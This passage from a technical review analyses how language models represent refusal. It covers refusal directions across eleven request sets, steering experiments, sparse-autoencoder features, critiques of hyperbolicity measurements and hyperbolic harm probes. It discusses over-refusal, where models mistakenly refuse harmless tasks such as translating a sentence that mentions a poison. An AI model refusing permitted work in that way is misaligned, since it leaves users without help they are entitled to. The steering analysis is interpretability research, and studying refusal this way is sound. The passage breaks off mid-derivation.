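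*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) provides a preliminary version of such a map. The researchers took features that affected refusal in a Llama model and recorded which categories of requests activated each one, using CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that models should not simply fulfil. Most features responded to the broad category of dangerous or sensitive topics, often together with other categories. This overlap could come from a shared parent category or from attributes that cut across the taxonomy.

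The category labels were too unreliable to show how types of harm are arranged. Three people labelled a sample of the features, using existing descriptions and the words that activated each feature most strongly. Their majority choice matched the automatic label only 13.42% of the time. The automatic method counted any activation above zero, so a feature could receive a label for a category it barely responded to. The researchers suggest that a larger autoencoder might produce more specific features.

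## How are reasons for refusing arranged?

Reasons for refusing give clearer evidence of a hierarchy than types of harm do, but the hierarchy is shallow. In one model, Joad and colleagues found that refusals on safety grounds form one group and refusals for inability or missing information form another. Their published cosines support this split but show almost no further nesting by reason within each group. Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap between the groups.

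### Eleven sets of requests

The researchers drew their requests from four datasets:

| Reason for refusing | Sets of requests |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | Harmful requests (WildGuardMix); hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice (SorryBench); safety concerns (CoCoNot) |
| Inability | Unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio, and humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person (both CoCoNot) |
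| Missing information | Incomplete requests and indeterminate ones, which are too ambiguous to answer (both CoCoNot) |
| Mistaken refusal | XSTest |

The last label is misleading. According to the appendix, the XSTest direction compares that benchmark's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, so it is another safety direction. In a separate experiment, the researchers built a direction from harmless requests that the model had refused. Its average cosine similarity with the main refusal direction was only about 0.10.

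Joad and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, but the cosines and clusters below are all from Gemma. They describe typical cosines as 0.4 to 0.6. In the full table, only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range; 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The cosines range from −0.06, between XSTest and incomplete requests, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime.

This spread is the evidence of structure. If the categories were equally spaced and shared a harmless baseline, every pair would have the same cosine, about 0.5 with the baseline the same distance away. Sampling error is probably too small to explain the differences. When the researchers took repeated samples of 32 prompts from one category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other. These figures somewhat overstate the stability for hate speech and professional advice, because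 those sets had at most 50 prompts, so the samples must have overlapped.

If we count XSTest as a safety set, the averages are:

| Pairs of directions | Number | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both inability or missing information | 6 | 0.64 |
| One from each group | 28 | 0.42 |

### One clear split and little below it

The published cosines are enough to run the four-point test. The distance here is 1 minus the cosine, as in the researchers' own clustering. The first row of this table tests the main split, and the other two look for groups within each side:

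| Four directions | Pairing with the smallest sum | Three sums | Delta | Inner branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot safety, hate speech, indeterminate, unsupported | Safety with hate speech; indeterminate with unsupported | 0.329, 0.748, 0.782 | 0.017 | 0.218 |
| Humanizing, unsupported, incomplete, indeterminate | Humanizing with unsupported; incomplete with indeterminate | 0.692, 0.695, 0.745 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
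| Hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, advice | Hate speech with inappropriate topics; crime with advice | 0.343, 0.351, 0.445 | 0.047 | 0.028 |

In the first row, the two largest sums are nearly equal and the inner branch is about 13 times as long as delta, as we would expect from a tree with two groups. The same split has the smallest sum for all 126 choices of two safety directions and two others. The match with the reasons is also unlikely to be luck. If we shuffled the 11 names, the four non-safety sets would make up the smaller group only once in 330 times.

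The second row shows no reliable split between inability and missing information. The expected pairing is ahead by only 0.003, and delta is larger than the inner branch. The two closest directions in this group are those for indeterminate and unsupported requests, with a cosine of 0.80, although the researchers assign them to different reasons.

The third row comes closest in this study to testing harm types, since all four sets come from SorryBench and share the same harmless prompts. It shows no clear pairing either. The model could still arrange harms as a tree elsewhere, because the researchers read the activations just before the reply, when the activations may mostly reflect the coming refusal.

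So the directions look roughly like two stars joined by one inner branch. This satisfies the third claim, that the distances fit a nested tree, only minimally and approximately. Some groups of four fit much worse. For example, the group of XSTest, inappropriate topics, humanizing requests and incomplete requests has a delta of 0.18 and an estimated inner branch of 0.20.

### Could the datasets explain the split?

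One more inner branch is hard to miss. WildGuardMix and XSTest pair with each other whichever two of the other nine directions we compare them with. Both are safety sets, but they also share a feature of the method: their harmful and harmless prompts come from the same dataset. The other nine directions subtract WildGuardMix's harmless prompts from the prompts of a different dataset:

direction = (harmful content + SorryBench's style) − WildGuardMix's style

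All nine directions therefore include a component pointing away from WildGuardMix's style, which could make them more alike. In the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, the style largely cancels out. This difference could produce the extra branch even if the model represented the reasons for refusing identically.

Dataset style may also affect the main split, because all four non-safety sets come from CoCoNot. CoCoNot's own safety set has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with these four sets, the same as their average with each other. The other safety sets each average no more than 0.56 with them.

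But the dataset does not explain everything. The CoCoNot safety set is even closer to the four SorryBench sets, with an average cosine of 0.85. In the first row of the table above, it pairs with hate speech from SorryBench rather than with either of the other CoCoNot sets. Joad and colleagues rightly make the same point about their clusters.

### Could topic explain it?

To check whether subject matter could explain the geometry, the researchers had a language model label the subject of every prompt that should be refused, without showing it the dataset's categories. They grouped the labels into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten. They conclude that subject matter alone cannot account for the geometry.

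This check shows that every set covers more than one topic, but the mix of topics could still vary between sets. A direction is a difference between averages, so it changes with the mix. If two sets both included politics and art, but one was mostly politics and the other mostly art, their directions could differ for that reason alone. A stronger test would give every set the same proportion of each topic and recompute the cosines.

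In a second check, a language model rewrote the 32 prompts in a set to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. The researchers rebuilt the direction from the new prompts, added it to Gemma's activations and classified the reasons the model gave for refusing 50 harmful requests:

| Rewriting | Target reason | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to inability | Inability | 6 | 26 |
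| Safety to missing information | Missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | Inability | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Inability to safety | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | Safety | 26 | 30 |

The first row is good evidence that the reason can change while the subject stays the same. The last three increases are small, and they are measured against the unsteered model, so we cannot tell whether the original directions would have had a similar effect. More importantly, the table measures the model's output, not whether a rewritten direction moves from one cluster to the other. We would need to know that to rule out topic as a cause of the clusters.

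### Matching the prompts more closely

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic by writing 213 groups of four prompts, with the same subject and form within each group. One prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asks for something it should not provide, such as a real person's private number. The other two prompts are harmless counterparts of these, each made with as few changes as possible. The researchers kept only groups in which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two.

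Subtracting the harmless counterparts gave one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. The shared-baseline problem does not explain such a high similarity. Even if the two harmless counterparts had identical activations, the cosine would be only 0.5 if that baseline and the two refusal types were all equally far apart.

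Both studies tested Gemma-2-9B. Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.71 in it, compared with the average of 0.42 between Joad and colleagues' two groups. The comparison is rough because the studies used different reasons for refusing and chose their layers differently. Still, it suggests that differences in the prompts explain some of the distance between the two groups, and that a matched set of prompts might give a shorter inner branch.

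The study also reports that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers follow from the cosine, so they are not additional evidence. If two directions have cosine *c*, each has a component of √((1 + *c*)/2) along the line midway between them.

Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A tree cannot represent this asymmetry, because the distance between two categories in a tree is the same in both directions. Part of the asymmetry may come from the classifiers' thresholds.

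The two kinds of refusal separated mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into the words they make more likely. The direction common to both kinds favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the safety side of the difference between them favoured "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". They describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later. Two reasons are too few to test for the nested groups of a tree. With more reasons, each could just as well branch directly from the common refusal, forming a star.

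Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied a reason for refusing that models recognise but rarely act on, which is that a question has no valid answer. They gave 11 models mathematics and programming questions of this kind, such as the cotangent of −540°, along with similar questions that had a valid answer. A single direction separated the two kinds well, with an average AUROC of 0.94, but its average cosine similarity with the safety refusal direction was only 0.09.

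They measured this after removing the 100 main directions of variation among the answerable questions. Without that step, the average cosine was 0.24, and about 81% of its size came from the part that the step removes, which they attribute to shared topic, format and syntax. Joad and colleagues' cosines include any such shared component, so the correction is worth trying on their data, although it might also remove some real similarity between refusals.

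The contrast between 0.09 and 0.70–0.79 may be due to whether the models refused. The models in Son and colleagues' study refused every request they were supposed to refuse, while those in Du and Hu's study almost never produced a standard refusal. If that explains the contrast, much of what different refusals have in common is the decision to refuse, and the reasons behind them may have little in common.

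### Refusals within tasks

The top level of a hierarchy could also be something other than the reason for refusing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B across tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. For example, the model might refuse to translate a sentence because it mentions a poison.

The activations grouped mainly by task. In the middle layers, the silhouette score for separating tasks reached 0.45, while the score for separating refused from answered requests within a task never exceeded 0.17. The mistaken refusals lay inside their task's cluster, and their average direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for correct refusals.

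Whether this is a tree depends on how the refusal direction, the step from answered to refused requests, differs between tasks. If the step were the same in every task, tasks and outcomes would form a grid. If each task had its own unrelated step, the distances would fit a tree, with tasks at the upper level and outcomes below them. Maskey and colleagues found that the steps varied by task, which favours a tree, but were partly aligned, so the arrangement may be somewhere between the two. The tasks also used distinctive instruction templates, which helps explain why they formed such clear groups.

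### Different directions have similar effects

Joad and colleagues next tested whether the 11 directions control different kinds of refusal. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The unsteered model had refused half of each group. They added one direction at a time to the model's activations.

At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Even a direction learned from incomplete requests could make the model refuse a clear, harmless question. The researchers describe the directions as a single control knob. There were exceptions, such as the incomplete direction in Qwen, with which the model refused about half of the prompts in each group.

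Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since all directions must look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. At a medium strength on Gemma, the four directions in the cluster for inability and missing information made the model refuse 38–40% of harmless prompts, while the seven in the safety cluster made it refuse 56–82%. The main split therefore matches a difference in behaviour, although the safety directions may simply be stronger.

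The directions differed more in the explanations they produced. The researchers classified Gemma's steered responses to 25 harmful prompts per direction. With the humanizing and unsupported directions, every refusal cited the model's inability. With the incomplete direction, 76% treated the request as unclear. With each of the seven safety directions, safety was the most common reason. The effect was less consistent in the other models. In Llama, for example, the humanizing and indeterminate directions most often produced safety explanations.

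The indeterminate direction produced explanations about inability 92% of the time, even though the dataset's label suggests missing information. This may explain why indeterminate requests are so close to unsupported ones in Gemma. Just before a reply, the activations may reflect what the model is about to say more than the category a person gave the request.

Weakening refusals had less uniform effects, as an intervention based on safety refusals left many other refusals in place. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between kinds of refusal. One dimension was enough to capture safety refusals, but five did not fully capture refusals of harmless requests by models instructed to refuse everything.

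### A shared core and a tail of specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions had similar effects. They ranked the features most associated with refusal in each of the 11 sets of requests. They report that all the sets share a core of features, including ones for harmful or prohibited content, and that a tail of other features belongs to only one or a few sets. The tail includes a feature for predictions about exact dates, from humanizing requests, and one for transcribing audio, from unsupported requests.

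Steering with the average of ten top features raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as the original directions did. Directions rebuilt from the refusal features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. So the 11 directions could be different mixtures of largely the same features.

A core with a tail is a star if each feature belongs either to every set or to only one. Suppose the distance between two sets is the number of features that belong to only one of them. Features common to all sets then add nothing to any distance, and a feature unique to one set lengthens only that set's outer branch. An inner branch requires features that several sets share and the rest lack, such as features active for every safety set but for none of the others.

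The researchers published the overlaps between the sets' top 1,000 features, out of 16,384. At the layer where they had computed the directions, the four sets from the first row of the earlier table have these overlaps:

| Pairing | Shared features |
|---|---|
| CoCoNot safety with hate speech; indeterminate with unsupported | 771 + 842 = 1,613 |
| CoCoNot safety with indeterminate; hate speech with unsupported | 780 + 824 = 1,604 |
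| CoCoNot safety with unsupported; hate speech with indeterminate | 793 + 951 = 1,744 |

The last pairing has the most features in common, so there is an inner branch, but that branch does not separate safety from the other reasons. CoCoNot's safety, unsupported and incomplete sets share features that most of the other sets lack. The branch between the safety sets and the others averages only about 19 features in length over all 126 comparisons. The feature lists are therefore somewhat nested, but they do not reproduce the two clusters of directions.

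These lists are weak evidence. They record only whether a feature ranks highly, so a tree could still exist in how strongly the features respond. An autoencoder usually activates only tens or hundreds of features for each token, so many entries in a list of 1,000 may have scores near zero. If the ranking breaks ties in the same order every time, the lists will overlap for no meaningful reason. The size of the core also seems to be wrong. The researchers report 878 to 893 features common to all 11 sets, depending on the layer, but some pairs of sets share fewer than 800, and the features common to all sets cannot outnumber those common to any two.

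The features are also hard to name. The language model that labelled them described one feature as requests with missing external content when given examples from all the datasets, but as malware and doxxing requests when given only examples about crime. Human annotators rarely agreed with the automatic labels in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, so a feature that activates for several categories is weak evidence of a shared branch.

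### Does refusal depend on the type of harm?

Even if a model represented many kinds of harm as a tree, it might decide whether to refuse based only on whether a request seems harmful at all. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested a related idea in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* by comparing refusal with moral judgment.

The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests that OLMo-3-7B judged differently. For each pair, the researcher copied part of the activations from one request to the other and measured how much of the full effect on refusal and on moral judgment this reproduced. The copied part covered between 1 and 16 directions associated with moral content:

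| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept changing the judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. A single direction for harm had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about as large as the effect of any of the sets of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends mainly on a general harm signal and not on the wider moral content. However, the sample is small, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

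Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions had about as much effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgment (0.79). The result for Qwen was inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal correlated with the harm signal, but the researcher did not run the copying experiment on it.

If refusal depends on one general signal, a model's activations could represent types of harm as a tree, with explosives separate from phishing, without those distinctions affecting whether it refuses. The experiment does not establish that this happens, because it varied moral content and not types of harm. About 76% of the effect on refusal in OLMo came from outside the 16 moral directions, and information about the type of harm could account for some of that 76%.

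The study also suggests that similarities measured just before the reply can be misleading. At that point, activations in the four models varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can look similar. The researcher estimated that 5% of random pairs would have a cosine above 0.51 or below −0.51 in Llama, and above 0.41 or below −0.41 in OLMo. Joad and colleagues measured Gemma's directions at a similar position. If Gemma's activations also vary along so few dimensions there, many of their moderate cosines could occur by chance, although chance would be unlikely to sort the sets so neatly by reason for refusal.

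A narrow bottleneck can also carry little detail. A tree with 55 subcategories can need up to 54 dimensions, while a single split between two groups needs only one. The model could therefore represent fine distinctions between harms at the end of the user's request and lose most of them by the time it starts its reply.

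## Are activation spaces hyperbolic in general?

Several studies report that ordinary language models have a tree-like, hyperbolic geometry without being trained to have one, but the evidence is weak. One study treats a score as a sign of hierarchy, though random vectors would get the same score, and the largest study reports scores that its own formula cannot produce. If activations in general did have this geometry, a tree of harm categories would be less surprising.

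### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

On a flat surface, a circle's circumference grows at a steady rate, by 2π for each unit of radius. On a curved surface, the rate itself changes. If the curvature *κ* is the same everywhere, the circumference *C* at radius *r* satisfies

*C*″(*r*) = −*κ* *C*(*r*)

In flat space *κ* is zero, so the growth never speeds up. When *κ* is −1, the growth speeds up in proportion to the size of the circle, which makes it exponential:

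*C*(*r*) = 2π sinh(*r*) = π(e^*r* − e^(−*r*))

In hyperbolic space, beyond a radius of about 2, each extra unit of radius multiplies a circle's circumference by roughly 2.7. At a radius of 10, the circumference is about 69,000, compared with 63 in flat space.

Trees grow in the same way. If every branch splits in two, a tree with 20 levels has 1,048,576 endpoints. Placing them one unit apart around a circle requires a radius of about 167,000 units in a flat plane, but 12.7 in the hyperbolic plane. Another level doubles the flat radius but adds only 0.7 to the hyperbolic one.

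Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, describe two common coordinate systems for hyperbolic space, the Poincaré ball and the Lorentz model. Both represent the same space, but training is often more stable in the Lorentz model. It describes an *n*-dimensional space with *n* + 1 coordinates and gives the first one a minus sign in the dot product:

⟨*x*, *y*⟩ = −*x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₁ + … + *xₙyₙ*

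The space consists of all points with ⟨*x*, *x*⟩ = −*K* and a positive first coordinate. In two dimensions, these points form a bowl. The curvature is −1/*K*, and the distance between two points, measured along the bowl, is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √*K* arccosh(−⟨*x*, *y*⟩ / *K*)

For example, let *K* be 1 and start at the bottom of the bowl, (1, 0, 0). Walking 5 units in one direction leads to (74.21, 74.20, 0), and walking 5 units at a right angle to it leads to (74.21, 0, 74.20). The product of these two points is about −5,507, so they are arccosh(5,507) = 9.31 apart. On a tree, the path between them would run back through the starting point and have length 10. The hyperbolic distance is much closer to this than the flat distance is, and it gets closer as the curvature becomes more negative:

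| Curvature | Distance between the two points |
|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 7.07 |
| −1/100 | 7.21 |
| −1/4 | 8.64 |
| −1 | 9.31 |
| −4 | 9.65 |
| Tree | 10 |

Curvature sets the scale at which a space stops looking flat. *The Quasi-hyperbolicity Constant of a Metric Space* (Dragomir and Nicas, 2019) notes that Gromov delta in the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1 never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however far apart the points are. For points that are far apart, delta is negligible compared with the distances between them. A very small square in the same plane is almost flat, and for its size it fits a tree about as badly as a square in the flat plane.

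The main advantage of hyperbolic space is that it needs few dimensions to represent a hierarchy. Patil and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a 2-dimensional hyperbolic model captured WordNet's noun hierarchy better than a 200-dimensional flat one. This advantage matters much less for activations, which already have thousands of dimensions.

Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding*, argue that hierarchical concepts must nevertheless overlap in flat space. They prove that a tree with *b* branches per node and *k* levels needs a radius that grows at least as fast as *b*^(*k*/*d*) in *d* flat dimensions. This bound is exponential in *k*, but it grows slowly when *d* is large. For the 20-level binary tree in 4,096 dimensions, 2^(20/4,096) is only about 1.003, so the theorem gives no reason to expect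 crowding.

### What scores should flat space give?

Researchers usually divide delta by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points in the set, and some then double the result. To interpret these scores, we need to know the highest score possible for points in flat space and the score of points with no structure.

Let *L*, *M* and *S* be the three sums in the four-point condition, from largest to smallest. Let *p* and *q* be the two distances in *L*, *a* and *c* those in *M*, and *b* and *d* those in *S*. Flat space obeys two old inequalities, Ptolemy's inequality and the quadrilateral inequality:

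*pq* ≤ *ac* + *bd*

*p*² + *q*² ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²

Adding twice the first to the second gives (*p* + *q*)² ≤ (*a* + *c*)² + (*b* + *d*)², or

*L*² ≤ *M*² + *S*² ≤ 2*M*²

So *M* is at least *L*/√2, as Dragomir and Nicas prove. Delta is half of *L* − *M*, and *L* is at most twice the diameter, since it is the sum of two distances. Therefore

delta / diameter ≤ 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293

A square reaches this limit. If its sides are 1, the three sums are 2.83, 2 and 2, so delta is 0.414. The diameter is 1.414, so the limit on the doubled scale is 2 × 0.414 / 1.414, or 0.586.

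Other kinds of distance can give higher values, but delta divided by the diameter can never exceed 0.5, or 1 on the doubled scale, because the triangle inequality alone implies that *L* is at most 2*M*. Four points spaced evenly around a sphere's equator reach this limit if we measure distances along the surface.

At the other extreme, random vectors in many dimensions score close to zero. Take random vectors of length 1 in *D* dimensions. Their dot products are typically about 1/√*D* in size, so all the distances are close to √2. The three sums differ only by noise of about the same size, 1/√*D*, and delta averages about 0.42/√*D*. These are approximate scores on the doubled scale:

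| Dimensions | Using the average delta | Using the largest delta in 1,000 sets of four |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

When points are all nearly the same distance apart, the only tree that fits them is a star, in which every point connects directly to the center. A low score in a high-dimensional space is therefore evidence of nesting only if the tree's inner branches are longer than random vectors would produce.

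### Low scores for tokens

The best-known claim that ordinary models are hyperbolic concerns token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Yang, B B and colleagues (2024) measured the distances between the token embeddings in each prompt. For four models and four sets of mathematics problems, the average scores on the doubled scale were 0.06 to 0.12. They treat 0 as a tree and 1 as flat, and conclude that the embeddings are strongly tree-like. Patil and colleagues' survey repeats these values as compelling evidence.

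The scale makes the result look stronger than it is. It runs from 0 to 1, but points in flat space cannot score above 0.586, so 0.12 is about a fifth of the maximum. The researchers compared the embeddings with trees (0), a random graph (0.62) and a sphere (0.99), but not with random vectors. They scored these reference spaces by taking the largest delta in 1,000 sets of four points. Scored the same way, random vectors would get about 0.04 in 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-7B's embeddings, and 0.08 in 1,000 dimensions. The real embeddings scored no lower, so their scores do not show more structure than a star, a tree in which every point connects only to a single center.

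A second argument in the same paper is based on embedding lengths. In LLaMA3-8B, function words such as "to" and "is" had an average length of 0.35, category words such as "animal" and "fruit" 0.50, and specific terms such as "dog" and "apple" 0.57. This pattern resembles a hierarchy with general words near the centre.

But ranking the words by frequency gives the same order. The function words appeared about 4,900 times on average, the category words 290 times and the specific terms 100 times. "To" is more common than "dog" but is not a broader category. Length also gives only one number per word, so it cannot show which words share a branch. The researchers caution that the relationship is only a correlation.

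The paper's main contribution is HypLoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model through hyperbolic space. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 80.8% with LoRA, the standard method, to 88.3%. This shows that the method is useful, but not that the model was already hyperbolic. By the paper's own approximation, HypLoRA multiplies the standard update by 1 + |*x*|²/(6*K*), where *x* is the input vector and *K* sets the curvature. Long vectors therefore change more than short ones, which could help whether or not the model's representations form a tree. Starting with *K* at 0.5 instead of 1 raised the average accuracy of another model, Gemma3-4B, from 75.8% to 77.8%.

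*HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a model built in hyperbolic space from the start. It justifies this design by arguing that current models don't completely capture the hierarchies in language because they rely on the operations of flat space. That argument is compatible with the earlier position if ordinary models capture the hierarchies partially, but the token scores don't establish even partial capture.

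### Low scores for social media posts

Zhong and colleagues applied the same measure to whole texts. They collected 6,514 posts from X on four topics, including the US election and interest rates, and had people label each post for emotion, thinking style, stance and intent. The average delta was about 0.015, and the scores on the doubled scale were 1.0–1.1% for all four topics. They conclude that human cognitive states have a strong hierarchical structure.

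If the scores use the average delta, random vectors would give almost the same result. They would score 1.0% in about 3,000 dimensions and 0.9% in 4,096, the input size of the researchers' hyperbolic network. Vectors from real posts probably vary along fewer dimensions, which would raise the score, so a score of 1% is compatible with some hierarchy. But the analysis includes no random baseline, so it cannot distinguish a nested tree from a star.

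The labels also suggest a grid rather than a tree. Each post gets one of 9 emotions, 8 thinking styles, 3 stances and 7 intents, which gives 1,512 possible combinations. Some of these lists have broader groups, such as positive and negative emotions, but a label from one list can combine with any label from the others. If distances between posts reflected all four labels equally, we would expect many violations of the four-point condition.

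GPT-4o got all four labels right for only 5.7% of posts, which Zhong and colleagues cite as further evidence of crowding. But its accuracies on the separate labels were 51.6%, 32.6%, 66.0% and 48.3%. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right 5.4% of the time, so the drop is what we would expect from answering four hard questions at once.

The model trained with the hyperbolic method got all four labels right for 15.5% of posts, compared with 12.2% for a version that used flat space. As with HypLoRA, this is evidence that a hyperbolic component can help in training, not that the original activations had hyperbolic distances.

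### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

The most extensive measurements come from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They gave ten open models 2,748 prompts from four benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, common sense and truthfulness. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and computed one score from the Euclidean distances between the tokens' activations, for a total of 818,904 scores.

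The main finding is a pattern across layers. These are the median scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

| Benchmark | Embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

The researchers conclude that the final layer is closer to a tree than the middle layers, which are far from tree-like, perhaps because they represent many competing relationships at once. In the six larger models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final-layer medians ranged from 0.405 to 0.694.

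These numbers can't be the score the paper defines, which is half the gap between the two largest sums, divided by the largest distance. For Euclidean distances, that score is at most 0.293, and every median in the table is higher. Doubling the score would raise the limit to 0.586, but 0.995 and several of the final-layer values are far above that too.

A different distance measure alone would not explain the score of 0.995 either. Without doubling, no distance that obeys the triangle inequality can score above 0.5. The same limit holds for cosine distance, because the quadrilateral inequality applies to squared distances. A score of 0.995 would require both doubling and a non-Euclidean distance, and the paper describes neither.

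Correct measurements of similar data give much lower values. HypLoRA reports average scores of 0.16 to 0.31 on the doubled scale (0.08 to 0.16 without doubling) for the final layers of two Gemma models. The models and most of the prompts were different, but these scores are all within the limit.

The error could have reversed the conclusion about the middle layers. Language models often have one token, usually the first, whose middle-layer activation is very far from all the others. That large distance appears once in each of the three sums, so it should cancel and leave delta close to zero. A mistake that stopped it from cancelling could give every prompt nearly the same high score. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the correct scores would be close to those of a star, and the apparent change at the final layer would have little to do with hierarchy.

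If the researchers used the same calculation throughout, the scores still show a real difference between layers and models. On a sample of 50 programming prompts, the median final-layer score was 0.665 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.422 for a version trained for programming, which scored lower on every prompt. For the code that the models wrote, the difference remained when the researchers used cosine distance, scaled the activations to equal length or centred them. Specialised training therefore seems to change how the activations are arranged, but we cannot tell whether it makes them more tree-like.

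Correcting the published scores requires knowing what went wrong. A quick way to find the error would be to rerun the calculation on a square, which should score 0.293, and on random vectors, which should score close to zero.

### Hyperbolic probes

Another approach is to train a probe that maps activations into hyperbolic space and compare it with one that maps them into flat space. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, does this on logic problems for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5, an ordinary chat model. The motivation, according to its author's *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, is that a diagram of a proof branches like a tree.

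The hyperbolic probes performed well at every layer. The flat probes were stable in the reasoning model's early layers but got much worse at its final layer, while in the chat model they did not decline. The author identified certain "thinking tokens" from the wording. At the final layer, probes that read only these tokens recovered far more hierarchical information than probes that averaged over all tokens.

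This is evidence that the reasoning model's final layer still contains information about the hierarchy and that a hyperbolic probe can extract it. But like the probe in *H-Probes*, this probe could create a tree-like geometry that the full activations lack. A hyperbolic probe also applies a nonlinear function, which might help by itself if the final activations vary greatly in length. A fair comparison would include flat probes that use an equally flexible function, and flat probes that fit squared distances, since squared distances in flat space can match the distances in any tree exactly.

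### Tokens are not harm categories

None of these studies compares harm categories. The HypLoRA study and the Atlas compare tokens within a prompt, Zhong and colleagues compare posts, and the workshop paper examines steps of reasoning. In a study of harm, each point would be a category mean.

Category means may not fit a tree even if the tokens they average do. Any subset of points that fit a tree also fits one, but the means are averages, not a subset. Tokens in a mathematics problem, for example, might fit a tree because of the sentence's grammar, and we couldn't infer from that whether explosives are close to firearms. Category means could also still fit a tree when the tokens fit one badly.

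But the random baseline also applies to harm categories. For random vectors, the estimated inner branch averages about 1.5 times the length of delta, so an inner branch slightly longer than delta is not enough to show nesting. In Joad and colleagues' refusal directions, the ratio for the main split is far above this average, but the ratio for the possible split between inability and missing information is below it.

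## Does hyperbolic geometry help to detect or sort harms?

Measuring distances in hyperbolic space does not seem to help a classifier detect harmful requests, but it may help to find items from the same or related categories. The most direct test is *HPS*, a 2026 code repository and preprint that covers one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reported gains are large for two image-and-text systems designed to use hyperbolic space, but the experiments do not separate the effect of curvature from that of training on safe and unsafe examples.

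### One set of activations, two kinds of distance

The project started from the idea that harm forms a tree, with violence above weapons and weapons above bombs, so a probe that measures distances in hyperbolic space might detect harm better. All its probes read the activation of the last token at six layers. The baseline is a separate linear classifier for each layer, with the six scores combined.

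The main hyperbolic probe projects each activation from 4,096 dimensions to 64 on a hyperbolic surface. It then computes 12 features that describe how the point moves from layer to layer, and a linear classifier uses them to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The baseline detected harmful prompts better, but the hyperbolic probe could have lost information by reducing each prompt to 12 numbers, so this result alone doesn't count against curvature.

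A second comparison removes that problem. Two classifiers both average the full activation over the six layers and apply one linear classifier. The only difference is that one of them also receives the extra coordinate that places a vector *x* on the surface of the Lorentz model:

*x*₀ = √(1/*k* + |*x*|²)

Here *k* is the strength of the curvature. The two classifiers performed equally well, so the hyperbolic coordinate added nothing.

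This result is broader than it looks. For a long vector, *x*₀ is almost the same as the vector's length. If *k* is 1 and the length is 10, for example, *x*₀ is 10.05. The classifier therefore learns only one new fact about each prompt, but that fact is enough to draw a curved boundary. Suppose *p* is a typical harmful point and *q* a typical harmless one. In the Lorentz model, *x* is closer to *p* than to *q* when

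*x*₀(*p*₀ − *q*₀) < *x* · (*p* − *q*)

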